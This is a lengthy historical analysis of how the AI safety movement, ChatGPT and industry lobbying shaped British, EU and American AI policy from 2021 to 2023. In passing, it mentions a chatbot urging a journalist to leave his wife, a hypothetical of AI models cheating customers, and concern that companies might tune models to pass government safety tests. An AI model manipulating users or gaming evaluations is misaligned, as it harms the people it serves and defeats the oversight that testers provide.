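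Somebody therefore had to explain that the remark was meant literally, and the safety movement did much of the explaining. The pause letter asked about propaganda and lost jobs as well as about nonhuman minds that might replace us. Its signatories included Yoshua Bengio, Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, and many of them had no connection with effective altruism. The extinction statement was much narrower, a single sentence that nobody could mistake for a warning about jobs. By then Lieu was willing to sign it.

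Press coverage followed the same pattern. ChatGPT gave journalists a reason to write about AI, and the movement often had the experts and numbers they were looking for. *The Overton Window widens* includes a New York Times column by Ezra Klein, who cited a 2022 survey in which the median AI expert gave a 10% chance that humanity would lose control of AI and suffer extinction or something similarly permanent. The survey came from AI Impacts, a research project that Open Philanthropy had helped to fund. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* complains that prestigious newspapers and magazines had started to promote the kind of scaremongering that used to be confined to tabloids, and cites an article by Yudkowsky in TIME.

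But an organiser cannot make eminent people sign things, and the most eminent signatory of the extinction statement fits the ChatGPT account best. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks made today's AI possible, said in a television interview in March 2023 that until quite recently he had expected general-purpose AI to take 20 to 50 years, but now thought it might take 20 or less. Asked whether AI might wipe out humanity, he said it was "not inconceivable". Hinton had not been given a fellowship, but he had seen what the new models could do, and he would probably have talked about the danger even if no nonprofit had asked for his signature.

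One defender of the movement replied to this sort of point that its earlier work had made it easy for people like Hinton and Bengio to read up on the arguments and speak openly. It is hard to know how much this mattered to Hinton, who could think of reasons to fear superhuman machines on his own. The idea is older than the movement, and anyone who had seen a *Terminator* film had encountered some version of it. Without the movement, extinction would probably still have come up in 2023, but in scattered interviews. Officials instead got a one-sentence statement signed by the leading scientists and company heads, which was much harder to dismiss.

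### COVID and the case against warning shots

A year before Barnett's essay, Nate Soares had argued almost the reverse. Soares runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which grew out of Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. In early 2021 he advised effective altruists to treat pandemic policy as a rehearsal for AI. COVID had killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, yet governments still funded "gain-of-function" research, which can make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Only a handful of researchers had much interest in continuing it. Soares reasoned that if governments could not agree to stop even that, they would not restrain AI, where the commercial pressure is enormous and the danger is harder to show. By autumn 2022, just before ChatGPT, he thought the movement had achieved "approximately nothing" on pandemics. He concluded that an AI warning shot,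 meaning an alarming event that humanity survived, probably would not change much either.

Soares considered the reply that advisers from the movement were still young and would have more influence in 20 years. He had some sympathy for it but doubted that sane advisers have much effect. Some of his readers pointed out that COVID was a single case, and that governments had taken sensible action on the Y2K computer bug, asteroids and loose Soviet warheads. One who had worked in Britain during the pandemic concluded that policy was easy to influence and that too few people tried. Another described how $30 billion for pandemic preparedness disappeared from Biden's Build Back Better plan. The funding's supporters knew enough people in the administration to get it proposed, but were not powerful enough to protect it from competing interests.

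Soares now looks too pessimistic about attention. One of his readers had set up a prediction market on whether some prominent event would make mainstream AI researchers take the risk more seriously by 2028, and it stood at 7%. Within eight months, Hinton and Bengio, two of the three winners of the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, had signed the extinction statement.

He was more accurate about action. Governments also paid plenty of attention to COVID, but they did not take the particular step he thought would help prevent the next pandemic. In 2023 no government stopped anyone from training a more powerful model. Tanglis and O'Grady wrote early in 2026 that Congress had still not regulated AI "in any meaningful way". Barnett's most specific prediction, to which he gave a probability of 60–90%, was that by 2035 the United States would adopt sensible requirements for finding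 out whether the most powerful models deceive people. Until that is settled, the pandemic comparison counts against Barnett's confidence that adequate rules will follow, though not against his claim that language models got governments interested.

### Who made the shock?

In the ChatGPT account, the chatbot came from outside the safety movement, but some of the people who had warned about superhuman AI helped create the company that made it.

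Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, argues that the movement caused what it feared because its belief in superhuman AI inspired ambitious people to build it, an argument Gebru and Torres also make. Jaan Tallinn, a major donor to AI safety, was an important early investor in DeepMind. Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a Future of Life Institute conference, and within months both were among OpenAI's founders. From 2015, effective altruists invited the leaders of AI companies to speak and recruit at their conferences. In 2013 Landau-Taylor had asked two leading rationalists whether raising awareness of the danger might speed up the research. He says that both agreed it might, and that neither argued the benefits would outweigh this risk.

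Landau-Taylor is hostile to the people he calls "AI Doomers", but he spent years around the rationalist community, so he was in a position to ask. Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024) makes much the same charge from outside that community. Altman gave the charge some support in February 2023, when he wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI.

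Open Philanthropy's money mattered too, at least early on. OpenAI has said that it received about $130 million in donations as a nonprofit, so the 2017 grant of $30 million would have been nearly a quarter of the total. But by the time OpenAI built ChatGPT, it had much more funding, since Microsoft had invested $1 billion in 2019.

Safety research may have contributed more than the money did. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for teaching an AI system goals that are hard to write down, by training it on people's judgments of which of two outputs is better. OpenAI later used a version of this method to turn a language model that only continued text into an assistant that answered questions politely. Without it, ChatGPT would have been much less pleasant to use and would presumably have drawn much less attention.

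A thought experiment on the Effective Altruism Forum takes this further by imagining a world in which Yudkowsky never influenced Bostrom, Hassabis or Altman. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic do not exist. Google and others still develop language models, but several years later, and they sell them to businesses for routine work such as answering emails and negotiating with suppliers. Nobody spends much on training them with human preferences. When a model cheats customers or bankrupts a financial firm, companies add monitoring dashboards, and governments write narrow rules for transport or finance. There is no equivalent of ChatGPT's launch and no talk of extinction. By 2027 companies have discovered what much larger models can do and race ahead with fewer precautions than in our world.

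The writer admits that this is a story, not evidence, but it shows an assumption behind the ChatGPT account. To say that governments would have responded to ChatGPT without the safety movement, we have to imagine a world with ChatGPT but without the movement, and it is unclear how that world would have come about.

But other companies were close behind. Meta had put Galactica online two weeks before ChatGPT, and Google already had a chatbot so fluent that in June 2022 one of its engineers publicly claimed it was sentient. Some company would probably have released a popular chatbot within a few years. If so, the movement changed the date of the shock, and perhaps its character, but the shock would have happened anyway.

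The movement's part in creating OpenAI also does little to support the preparation account, since the think tanks, fellowships and policy research did not produce ChatGPT. If the movement hastened the emergency it was preparing governments for, it left them less time to prepare. Landau-Taylor expects the pattern to repeat in Washington. He thinks officials who become convinced that AI is all-powerful will develop it for the military, as American governments have done with other powerful technologies.

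### Was the public ahead of the experts?

Holly Elmore, who leads the protest group PauseAI US, has a different complaint about the insiders. She argues that the public was ready to support strong measures in 2023 and that the safety experts did not believe it. In *Overton window shift amnesia*, she writes that experts around her in Berkeley told her a pause was all but impossible, technically and politically. (The Overton window is the range of opinions people can express without seeming extreme.) They also thought extinction was too "weird" a subject for a mass movement. When she mentioned that a pause had polled well after the open letter, they answered that voters did not care much about the issue.

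The polls do support her about what people said. *The Overton Window widens* cites a survey in which 55% of Americans thought AI could eventually pose an existential threat, and links to another, from early April 2023, in which 46% were concerned about extinction and 69% supported a six-month pause. The list is also evidence of the timidity she describes, because it was written to reassure people who were nervous about mentioning the subject in public. The congressional staff Akash met that May and June did not laugh either.

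Still, the Berkeley experts had a point. It is easy to tell a pollster that you favour a pause, and in spring 2023 most respondents had given the question very little thought. Politicians care more about what voters will punish them for. Elmore answers that this has changed too, and that Americans now rank the danger of AI above abortion or guns. But a ranking from 2026 cannot show how much voters would have cared three years earlier.

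Elmore and Barnett both observed that ordinary people and politicians took the danger more seriously than the movement had expected, but they drew opposite lessons. Barnett feared hasty, badly designed rules, so he wanted careful messages and expert advice rather than broad public campaigns. Elmore wanted protests. If she is right, the movement's mistake in 2023 was to ask for less than the public would have accepted. But the organised opposition that Leicht describes might have formed even sooner in response to a louder campaign.

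## The first test: what governments did before ChatGPT

If ChatGPT is what moved governments, they should have shown little interest in the dangers of very powerful AI before its release on 30 November 2022. Earlier interest in AI more generally would still fit this account. The New Atlantis' *How the State Built This AI Moment* points out that governments had been producing AI strategies since at least 2017, mostly to speed up research and commercial use. The ChatGPT account would be weaker if, while the public was paying no attention, a government had taken up extreme risks or the most general AI models because safety groups asked it to.

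The preparation account predicts some successes of that kind, probably modest, where officials already trusted researchers from the movement. The capture account predicts them too, since rich donors were paying many of the same researchers. But it also predicts that the measures would serve the donors or the AI companies and push other people's concerns aside.

### How to test a cause in a single case

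Historians and political scientists often have to explain a decision that they can't rerun without the suspected cause. They use a method called process tracing, in which they follow the decision step by step and ask what evidence each explanation would lead them to expect. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera named several kinds of test in a 1997 guide for students, and two are useful here.

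A theory must pass a "hoop test" to remain plausible. If a think tank says its report caused a law, the report must have come out before the law's authors made up their minds. Failing this test rules out the claim, but passing it proves little, because many reports come out before any given law.

"Smoking gun" evidence nearly proves a theory. An example would be an email in which the official who drafted the law says she took a clause from the think tank's report. Not finding such an email is only weak evidence against the think tank's influence, since officials rarely explain where they got their ideas.

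In both cases, the evidence is stronger the more surprising it would be if the theory were false. It isn't surprising for a think tank to recommend something a government already wanted to do, so each case requires comparing the safety movement's explanation with a rival one.

### Britain's sentence about general AI

In September 2021 the British government published a ten-year plan, the *National AI Strategy*. Most of it concerns research, skills, data and economic growth, but near the end the government says it takes seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning AGI whose goals do not match humans' goals. In the last two of the plan's ten actions on governing AI, it promised to assess long-term AI risks across departments and to work with the security services, the armed forces and leading researchers on preventing catastrophes.

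This is the best case for the safety movement's influence before ChatGPT, because the government explicitly gave extreme risk as a reason and safety researchers had just asked for something very similar. In June 2021, *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and colleagues, 2021) recommended how Britain should prepare for extreme risks. Its authors included researchers from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and a London think tank, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. They knew from an earlier government review that an AI strategy was coming. They asked the government to build its own capacity to track progress in AI, at about £600,000 a year, and to bring in more technical experts, at about £1.5 million.

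Three months later the government promised to monitor AI progress in a "more precise and timely" way and to evaluate its own technical expertise. The philosopher Toby Ord had also put these ideas to Parliament. His *Written evidence (RSK0033)* proposed a small AI Risk Unit in the business department to work on safety research, foresight and technical hiring. The strategy gave similar tasks to the existing Office for AI and did not create the unit.

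Ministers knew of these researchers. CSER's *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy* quotes Penny Mordaunt, then Paymaster General, as saying the government needed to follow the work of "organisations like the Oxford Institute on the Future of Humanity".

So the claim that safety researchers influenced the strategy passes the hoop test comfortably, but there is no smoking gun. The government credited its AI Council, an independent group of experts, with a "key role" in the strategy, and did not say who had suggested the passage on AGI. When the strategy appeared, Ord and Ó hÉigeartaigh, who worked at the Oxford and Cambridge institutes, welcomed its commitments on catastrophic risk but did not claim to have inspired them. Markus Anderljung, who helped write *Future Proof*, also wrote GovAI's history of British AI regulation with Ritchie and other colleagues. They give the passage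 on catastrophic risk one sentence and take no credit for it.

Other causes could explain why the subject came up. DeepMind was in London and had been talking about AGI for a decade. Boris Johnson, prime minister when the strategy came out, had asked the UN General Assembly in 2019 whether AI would bring helpful robots or "pink-eyed terminators", as Ritchie and colleagues recall. The pandemic had given ministers a good reason to think about rare disasters. But these causes don't explain why the strategy used "non-aligned", a term from safety research, or why its list of tasks was so close to the one in *Future Proof*. The researchers probably influenced this passage, and somebody in government was willing to include it.

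They had much less influence on what happened next. Ord and Ó hÉigeartaigh had warned that the government needed to fund its commitments. In July 2022 the government published a paper on AI regulation that, according to Ritchie and colleagues, asked regulators to concentrate on "high-risk concerns rather than hypothetical or low risks". The full white paper, which the strategy had promised for early 2022, came out in March 2023 and put off specific rules for large language models. The movement had got a sentence into a government strategy before ChatGPT was released, but this did not make AI safety a priority.

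### General-purpose AI in the EU drafts

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Boine and Rolnick (2023) explain in *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act* that the proposal relied heavily on a system's "intended purpose", which helped determine whether the law treated it as high-risk. Software for screening job applicants, for example, would have to meet strict requirements. But the proposal had no good way of dealing with a large language model, which can screen job applicants, write poems or translate contracts even if its maker intended none of these uses in particular.

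The drafts then changed quickly:

- **August 2021:** The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021) comes out.
- **November 2021:** Slovenia, which is chairing the Council of the EU, the body that represents the member states, adds an article on general-purpose AI. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) explains that its aim was to keep such systems out of the law unless someone used them in a high-risk application.
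- **March 2022:** The Future of Life Institute's *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* (2022) begins with a chapter on general-purpose systems. The institute later proposes detailed changes to the Slovenian text.
- **May 2022:** France, now in the chair, circulates a draft that sets requirements for general-purpose systems.
- **December 2022:** EU ministers adopt a common position that keeps some requirements for general-purpose systems.

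National diplomats settled the text of this position on 18 November, twelve days before ChatGPT's release, so attention to general-purpose AI in Brussels did not begin with the chatbot. Ministers adopted the position on 6 December, six days after the release. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* also notes that EU legislators were already discussing the proposal when ChatGPT became popular.

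The member states' position was fairly mild. If companies could use a general-purpose system for high-risk purposes, its maker would have to meet some of the requirements for high-risk systems, but the Commission would work out the details later. A maker could generally avoid these requirements by ruling out all high-risk uses in its instructions. The position did not include a compute threshold or a category for the most dangerous models, both of which entered the law in 2023.

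The Future of Life Institute may deserve some of the credit, because it had pressed the issue before France changed the draft. But extreme risk was not the member states' reason for the change. The intended-purpose problem would have bothered any competent lawyer, even one who had never heard of existential risk. It also mattered to European companies that expected to build products on American models, because most of the legal burden would fall on those companies unless the models' makers had some duties too. Even the Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) opens with the modest argument that AI can progress very rapidly and the law should be ready.

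The Slovenian article lists examples of general-purpose functions, including question answering and translation, that OpenAI's GPT-3 could already perform in 2020. Specialists in Brussels could see how language models were developing before the public could. A defender of the ChatGPT account can fairly say that visible progress in AI was already influencing this small group, and that ChatGPT later influenced a much larger one. The EU drafts are therefore weaker evidence of the safety movement's influence than their dates suggest.

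They are also bad evidence for capture by the AI industry. The New Atlantis, drawing on research by the watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory, reports that big technology companies worked to keep general-purpose AI out of the Act and shift the burden to the firms that used it. The Future of Life Institute asked for the opposite. A critic could still object to the influence of the institute's donors, but would have to explain why a network serving the companies lobbied against them.

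To show that the institute was decisive, a historian would want a member state's comments on the Slovenian draft that repeated the institute's arguments, or an official who remembered changing sides after a meeting. Without such evidence, the most likely explanation is that the institute pressed for action on a problem that several other people had good reason to fix.

### American chip controls

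On 7 October 2022, less than eight weeks before ChatGPT, the Biden administration restricted sales to China of the most advanced chips for training AI and the equipment for making them. Unlike the British strategy, this was binding law with large costs. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) says the controls surprised Nvidia and its lobbyists struggled to make progress in Washington.

The evidence about who was behind the controls is unusually good. For WIRED's *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China’s AI Future*, reporters interviewed more than ten former officials and policy experts. They identified four people who had worked at CSET, the think tank that Open Philanthropy funded, before they joined the administration:

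- Tarun Chhabra, who in February 2020 co-wrote a report urging the United States and its allies to coordinate the terms on which they sold advanced AI chips to China;
- Saif Khan, who that April co-wrote a paper recommending controls on chipmaking equipment;
- Ben Buchanan, who that August described computing power as a key input to AI and warned that the United States was running out of time to restrict China's access to it;
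- Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director.

Several former officials told WIRED that Chhabra's determination and skill with the bureaucracy were central to getting the policy through. Buchanan's version is similar. In *International AI Policy* (2024), the transcript of an event at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, he says that a small group, including himself, Chhabra and Chris McGuire, saw how important computing power was and that America had a strong position in the chip trade. McGuire came from the State Department and had worked on the report of the AI commission that Congress created. Buchanan credits the president and the national security adviser with listening to "a bunch of tech folks" and making the decision "all before ChatGPT".

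That is close to conclusive evidence of influence through staff. It is weaker evidence that CSET's papers had influence. Khan had wanted to deny China the equipment so that it would go on depending on democracies for its best chips. In 2021, according to WIRED, some officials decided that dependence was no longer enough and that the United States should cut off the chips too. The people therefore mattered more than their papers, much as Dafoe had expected, because they could change their proposal as circumstances changed.

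But it is much harder to show that fear of catastrophe was behind the controls. The government's official reasons were China's military modernisation and its use of surveillance technology to abuse human rights. Speaking unofficially to WIRED, officials gave a mixture of motives. Some were thinking explicitly of AGI, and worried that a country with powerful AI could use it to build still better AI and leave its rivals far behind. Others were thinking of propaganda, hacking or biological weapons, and others of reports that American software had helped China develop hypersonic missiles. When an interviewer asked Buchanan whether he had been thinking of more general AI models in 2022, he said he had long been convinced of their importance but would not speak for his colleagues. He also said that the evidence of China's military use of American chips was "kind of all you need".

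According to WIRED, the officials who were thinking about AGI feared that China would build it first. They were not necessarily thinking about losing control of it. In September 2022, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said America must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. Chivvis's (2026) Carnegie Endowment report on Biden's China policy covers the controls under technology competition and AI safety in a separate chapter on guardrails between the two countries.

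Competition with China would probably have produced some new restrictions without CSET. In 2019 the Trump administration cut the Chinese company Huawei off from American suppliers. In 2020 it extended the ban to chips made abroad with American technology, and it later restricted SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. It also worked with the Dutch government to keep the most advanced chipmaking equipment out of China. The Biden administration used the same legal tools. Alan Estevez, who ran export controls under Biden, told WIRED that he and Chhabra "argued all the time" about how to constrain China, but not about whether to.

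The rival explanation accounts less well for the form the controls took. Trump's measures mostly targeted particular companies. Kevin Wolf, a former export control official, told WIRED that the Huawei rule covered items that "had nothing to do with any AI". Biden's rule applied to all of China and targeted the computing power behind advanced AI, which the CSET group had spent years writing about. Estevez remembers the White House asking for broader restrictions than the Commerce Department wanted. CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI* called the result a transformation of American policy. Without these four people, the government would probably still have placed further restrictions on Chinese technology companies, but it might not have issued this rule in 2022.

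### A standards law and a bill of rights

Two other American measures from these years are useful because the safety movement had little to do with starting them.

On 1 January 2021 Congress overrode President Trump's veto of the annual defence bill, which contained a long section on AI. Trump had vetoed the bill over other matters, including the legal protections of social media companies. The AI section gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a non-regulatory federal agency, two years to develop a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. Congress listed qualities of "trustworthy" AI such as safety, privacy, robustness, fairness and explainability, but did not mention human extinction or loss of control.

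This law can be explained without a safety movement. The House science committee wanted a national programme for AI research, companies wanted common standards, and members of both parties wanted to keep ahead of China. Gregory Allen, who interviewed Buchanan for CSIS and had worked in the Defense Department under Trump, recalls that AI was fairly bipartisan then and that Trump's executive orders on AI dealt with safety and standards.

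The movement's ideas came in at a later stage, which is the kind of influence Kingdon found specialists to have. While NIST was drafting the framework in 2022, researchers at Berkeley and elsewhere published guidance on how it could cover catastrophic risks. The finished version, from January 2023, advises organisations to safely stop developing or using a system if, among other things, "catastrophic risks are present". NIST had been publishing drafts since March 2022, so ChatGPT cannot explain the framework. But one phrase in a voluntary document doesn't prove that the Berkeley researchers put it there, since risk managers in other industries also talk about catastrophe.

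The White House published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights on 4 October 2022, three days before the chip controls. It set out five principles: people should have safe and effective systems, protection from discrimination by algorithms, privacy, an explanation when an automated system affects them, and a person to turn to when something goes wrong. It justified these principles by citing harms that people were already suffering in areas such as hiring, housing and health care. Buchanan credits the Blueprint to Alondra Nelson, a sociologist, and her team at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. They drew on years of work by civil rights groups and researchers who study bias in AI, a community with little connection to effective altruism.

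This counts against the ChatGPT account only if that account means governments ignored all of AI's dangers before the chatbot, which its defenders need not claim. The Blueprint counts more heavily against the version of the capture account in which safety donors had already crowded out attention to present harms, since people who cared about those harms held senior posts and wrote what Buchanan calls "probably the first big public facing thing we did". Much like the safety researchers, they had prepared by building up expertise before taking government jobs.

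The Blueprint was not binding, while the chip controls had the force of law. But this difference is weak evidence of whose concerns the White House valued more, because the president could already restrict exports on national security grounds, whereas a general law against discrimination by algorithms would have needed Congress. At the same CSIS event, a panellist had complained that the Blueprint and Biden's later national security memorandum on AI seemed to come from two different administrations. Buchanan insisted that the same people had written Biden's AI policy and that it was consistent. The more natural reading is that two communities influenced the administration, each most strongly in the part of government where its people worked.

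### What the timing is worth

A calculation with made-up numbers shows how much we can learn from this kind of evidence. Suppose that exactly one of the three accounts is right, and that we start by thinking each equally likely. We then learn that, before ChatGPT, a government adopted a measure that safety groups had been pushing for. Suppose the probability of this is 0.6 if the preparation account is right, 0.5 if the capture account is right and 0.2 if the ChatGPT account is right. The last figure isn't zero because groups sometimes ask for things that governments were going to do anyway.

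By Bayes' rule, we multiply each account's starting probability by the probability of the evidence if that account is true, then divide by the sum of these products for all three. The starting probabilities are equal, so they cancel out, and we divide 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2 by their sum, 1.3.

| Account | Starting probability | Probability of such a measure | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 33% | 0.6 | 0.6 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 46% |
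| Capture | 33% | 0.5 | 0.5 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 38% |
| ChatGPT | 33% | 0.2 | 0.2 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 15% |

The ChatGPT account's probability falls by more than half, while the other two stay close together. More evidence of the same kind would separate those two only slowly. If we learned of a second, independent measure with the same probabilities, the figures would be about 55%, 38% and 6%, and the capture account's figure would not have changed.

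The result depends heavily on the 0.2, and the right value varies a good deal from case to case. 0.2 seems about right for the British passage on AGI, which would be rather surprising without pressure from the safety movement. It is too low for the chip controls if rivalry with China would probably have led to something similar. With 0.5 instead, the results are about 38%, 31% and 31%, hardly different from where we started. The right value for the EU drafts is probably somewhere in between. The NIST law and the Blueprint should be left out of the calculation, because safety groups did not push for either of them at the start.

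The calculation also leaves out evidence for the ChatGPT account. Before ChatGPT, none of these governments had responded to the risk of catastrophe by requiring a company to test a model or report on it. We would strongly expect this absence if the ChatGPT account were right. Under the preparation account, it needs a further explanation, either that the work was not finished or that officials were not yet ready to listen. The calculation also assumes that only one account can be right, although more than one can be partly right. The record before December 2022 rules out only the strong claim that the earlier work hardly affected anything governments did.

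This history is much weaker evidence on whether the preparation or the capture account is nearer the truth, because the accounts differ on whether the network's influence was good, not on whether it mattered. An admirer of CSET can describe the chip controls as the work of experts who understood a danger before the public did. A critic can cite the same papers, names and dates and describe the controls as the work of a donor's think tank whose staff moved into the White House and started a technological race in earnest. Open Philanthropy had worried in 2019 that American officials cared too much about technological superiority, and three years later people from the think tank it had funded helped to write a policy meant to preserve that superiority. Whether the controls were a success depends on how they affected the risk of catastrophe and who gained from them, not on when the government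 adopted them.

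## Who shaped the decisions of 2023

We know much more about the decisions of 2023 than about earlier ones, because journalists and a Senate committee asked who had influenced the officials responsible, and several answered. Their memories may not be fully reliable, because people tend to remember their own part in a decision they are proud of, and some of the officials' accounts conflict on who proposed what.

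### Downing Street before and after ChatGPT

A few people close to the British government took language models seriously before the public could use one. James Phillips, a neuroscientist, joined Downing Street in 2020 after Dominic Cummings, Boris Johnson's chief adviser, advertised for "weirdos and misfits". Dunn (2026) reports in *The silent coup* that Phillips warned a group of MPs in 2021 that an AI model could reflect somebody else's politics, and was asked, "What's AI?"

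Phillips's case only partly fits the preparation account. He was an expert in the right place early, but he got there through a public advertisement rather than a donor's fellowship. He warned those MPs about political bias, not extinction, and the warning seems to have had no effect.

In the summer of 2022, after a business meeting, Reid Hoffman, then on OpenAI's board, showed ChatGPT to Matt Clifford, the investor who later represented Sunak at the Bletchley summit. Clifford asked whether any government had seen it. None had, so he arranged for Sam Altman to meet Sunak, who soon became prime minister. According to *Matt Clifford* (Clarke, 2025), the demonstration impressed Sunak, but he did not immediately understand what it implied, and the worldwide reaction to ChatGPT that winter surprised him.

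This is unusually good evidence for the ChatGPT account. Sunak saw the technology in private and then watched the public discover it, and only the second experience seems to have made AI urgent for him. But he was not yet prime minister when he met Altman, and ChatGPT's release did not immediately change his policy. Four months later, his government published a white paper that still called rules for large language models premature. His policy changed between late March and June 2023, after GPT-4, the pause letter and Geoffrey Hinton's resignation from Google, so ChatGPT's full effect may have depended on the warnings that followed it.

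Some of those warnings came from AI companies. Henry de Zoete, an adviser who had worked with Altman in Silicon Valley, told Simon Case, then head of the civil service, that executives from OpenAI and Anthropic had told the White House they did not fully understand what their models were doing or what risks the models posed. De Zoete arranged the same briefing for the British government. Dunn says he arrived in Downing Street in 2022, but the UK Government's official biography, *Henry De Zoete*, lists him as the prime minister's AI adviser from 2023, so the briefing may have come before or after ChatGPT's release.

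Early in 2023, Altman played Sunak a convincing fake of the prime minister's voice. Demis Hassabis briefed Sunak that year on whether AI threatened human existence. Hinton, who had no product to sell, told the Cabinet Office minister Alex Burghart that superintelligence carried huge risks. Someone at that meeting remembers Hinton pointing out that Donald Trump had sent a mob to the US Capitol just by tweeting, and asking what a superintelligence on Twitter could get people to do.

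None of these people needed a grant from Open Philanthropy to gain access to government. The British record favours the account in which ChatGPT drew the government's attention to AI, and company executives and a famous scientist explained what the new models might lead to. The government itself gave two views of ChatGPT's importance that autumn. The ministerial foreword to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) called its release "a Sputnik moment for humanity". Clifford wrote in The House's *Britain can become a leader in AI safety* (2023) that it was a mistake to see ChatGPT as a watershed, because it was one point on an exponential curve. By his figures, GPT-4 had taken 100 million times more computing power than a celebrated image-recognition model of a decade before. Safety researchers often cited this growth in computing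 power, but a technology investor could have noticed it independently.

### The meeting of 24 May

Altman, Hassabis and Anthropic's Dario Amodei met Sunak in Downing Street on 24 May 2023. The joint statement, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (UK Government, 2023), says they discussed risks ranging from disinformation and national security to "existential threats". It says Britain was well placed to lead international discussion but does not mention a summit.

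Accounts of the meeting differ over who raised the dangers. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that the talk began politely with economic opportunities, until Sunak surprised his visitors by asking about risks. According to TIME, he wanted to know why they had signed a declaration ranking AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and he invited them to a summit that Britain was already planning. Ritchie and colleagues instead write that the company heads argued that Britain could lead a summit. In The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Sunak remembered the company heads telling him that AI's abilities were accelerating and that the pace had surprised even them.

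TIME's dates are also a problem. The Center for AI Safety published the extinction statement on 30 May, six days after the meeting. Sunak could have heard about it beforehand, since the organisers had to collect signatures first. But it is at least as likely that TIME's two unnamed sources, speaking more than a year later, conflated separate conversations. Either way, it is unclear whether the companies gave Sunak the idea of a summit.

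The government had already announced £100 million for the taskforce in April, so the meeting cannot have led to its creation. TIME credits Clifford with helping to design the taskforce that spring, on the model of the unit that had bought Britain's COVID vaccines. The meeting does seem to have produced a promise from all three companies to let the government examine their models early. Sunak announced the promise on 12 June, telling a technology conference that "the very pioneers of AI" were warning about extreme risks. According to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023), policymakers were by then panicking over the extinction statement and had barely begun to think about how to respond to chatbots.

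### Testing on the companies' terms

The companies had promised "early or priority access", but Downing Street had not settled what this meant. According to TIME, the government first asked for the models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which would have let its researchers study a model's inner workings as well as its answers. The companies would not consider it, because anyone with the weights has a copy of the model, and other governments would soon ask for them too. Officials dropped the request after realising they could run the tests they wanted through a chat window. They privately admitted that asking had been a mistake.

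The two sides then argued about snooping, because employees might watch tests run on the companies' computers and adjust the models to pass them. The companies agreed not to keep logs of the tests or make individual testers identify themselves. In return, the testers would not type in classified information. For example, to find out whether a model could help someone make a dangerous virus, they would ask about a harmless one that takes similar skills to make.

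This is the best British evidence for the capture account, though it concerns the companies rather than the donors. Because no law backed them, officials thought keeping good relations with the companies was more important than pressing for deeper access. But the companies' bargaining power does not show that they wanted the institute set up, and Meta, one of the largest, disliked the whole approach. A former official told Dunn that Nick Clegg, then Meta's chief lobbyist, complained that the government was putting people off AI.

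The idea that a government should inspect AI models for itself predated the taskforce. Besides the proposals in *Future Proof*, Jess Whittlestone, a Cambridge researcher, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had argued in a 2021 paper that governments should build their own capacity to measure and monitor AI systems. Supporters of the preparation account can point to Whittlestone's role in that paper, and supporters of the capture account to Clark's. Clark evidently doubted that governments could do this well, as Ritchie and colleagues quote him as saying that two years earlier he would have expected a government body for testing unreleased models to go "extraordinarily wrong".

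### Who staffed the institute

Sunak's choice of Ian Hogarth to lead the taskforce did more than any document to define its purpose. In April 2023 Hogarth had published an essay in the Financial Times that called for slowing the race to "God-like AI", and TIME's *Ian Hogarth* describes him wanting to do inside government the kind of safety research that only companies could then do. He had invested early in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining the taskforce. Anyone who had read his essay knew which risks he would take seriously, though he had not come through a safety movement fellowship.

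The people he recruited had much closer ties to the field. Jade Leung left OpenAI in October 2023, taking a large pay cut, and became the institute's chief technology officer (Perrigo 2024, *Jade Leung*). She had earlier helped found GovAI at Oxford. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, writes in *Why I joined AISI* that he had led safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind. Few people anywhere had tested language models for dangerous abilities, and nearly all of them worked at companies or at nonprofits funded by AI safety donors. Britain was able to staff the institute within months only because others had been training such people since the mid-2010s.

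The preparation account and the capture account are also hardest to tell apart here. These people had learned which dangers to look for in the same careers that made them competent. UK Government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* describes an official remit broader than extinction, ranging from bias and misinformation to loss of control. But the institute's early teams concentrated on biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that act on their own, which is roughly what one would expect from a staff drawn from AI safety teams and the intelligence services.

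### What alarmed the White House

In Washington, Bruce Reed, the White House deputy chief of staff, took charge of AI strategy at the request of Biden and his chief of staff, Jeff Zients. Reed had spent his career in Democratic domestic policy. *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order* reports that in the spring of 2023, when people were worrying about plagiarism, lost jobs and a Microsoft chatbot that had urged a journalist to leave his wife, Reed began to think they were not worried enough. He invited Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, to the White House with colleagues from the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit best known for criticising social media.

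Biden seems to have reacted much as Sunak did. Arati Prabhakar, his science adviser, showed him ChatGPT that spring. When the executive order came out, Reed told the Associated Press that the president had seen fake pictures of himself and his dog, and had learned that three seconds of someone's voice are enough to fake a whole conversation. While at Camp David, Biden had also watched a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI, which Reed said had given the president plenty more to worry about.

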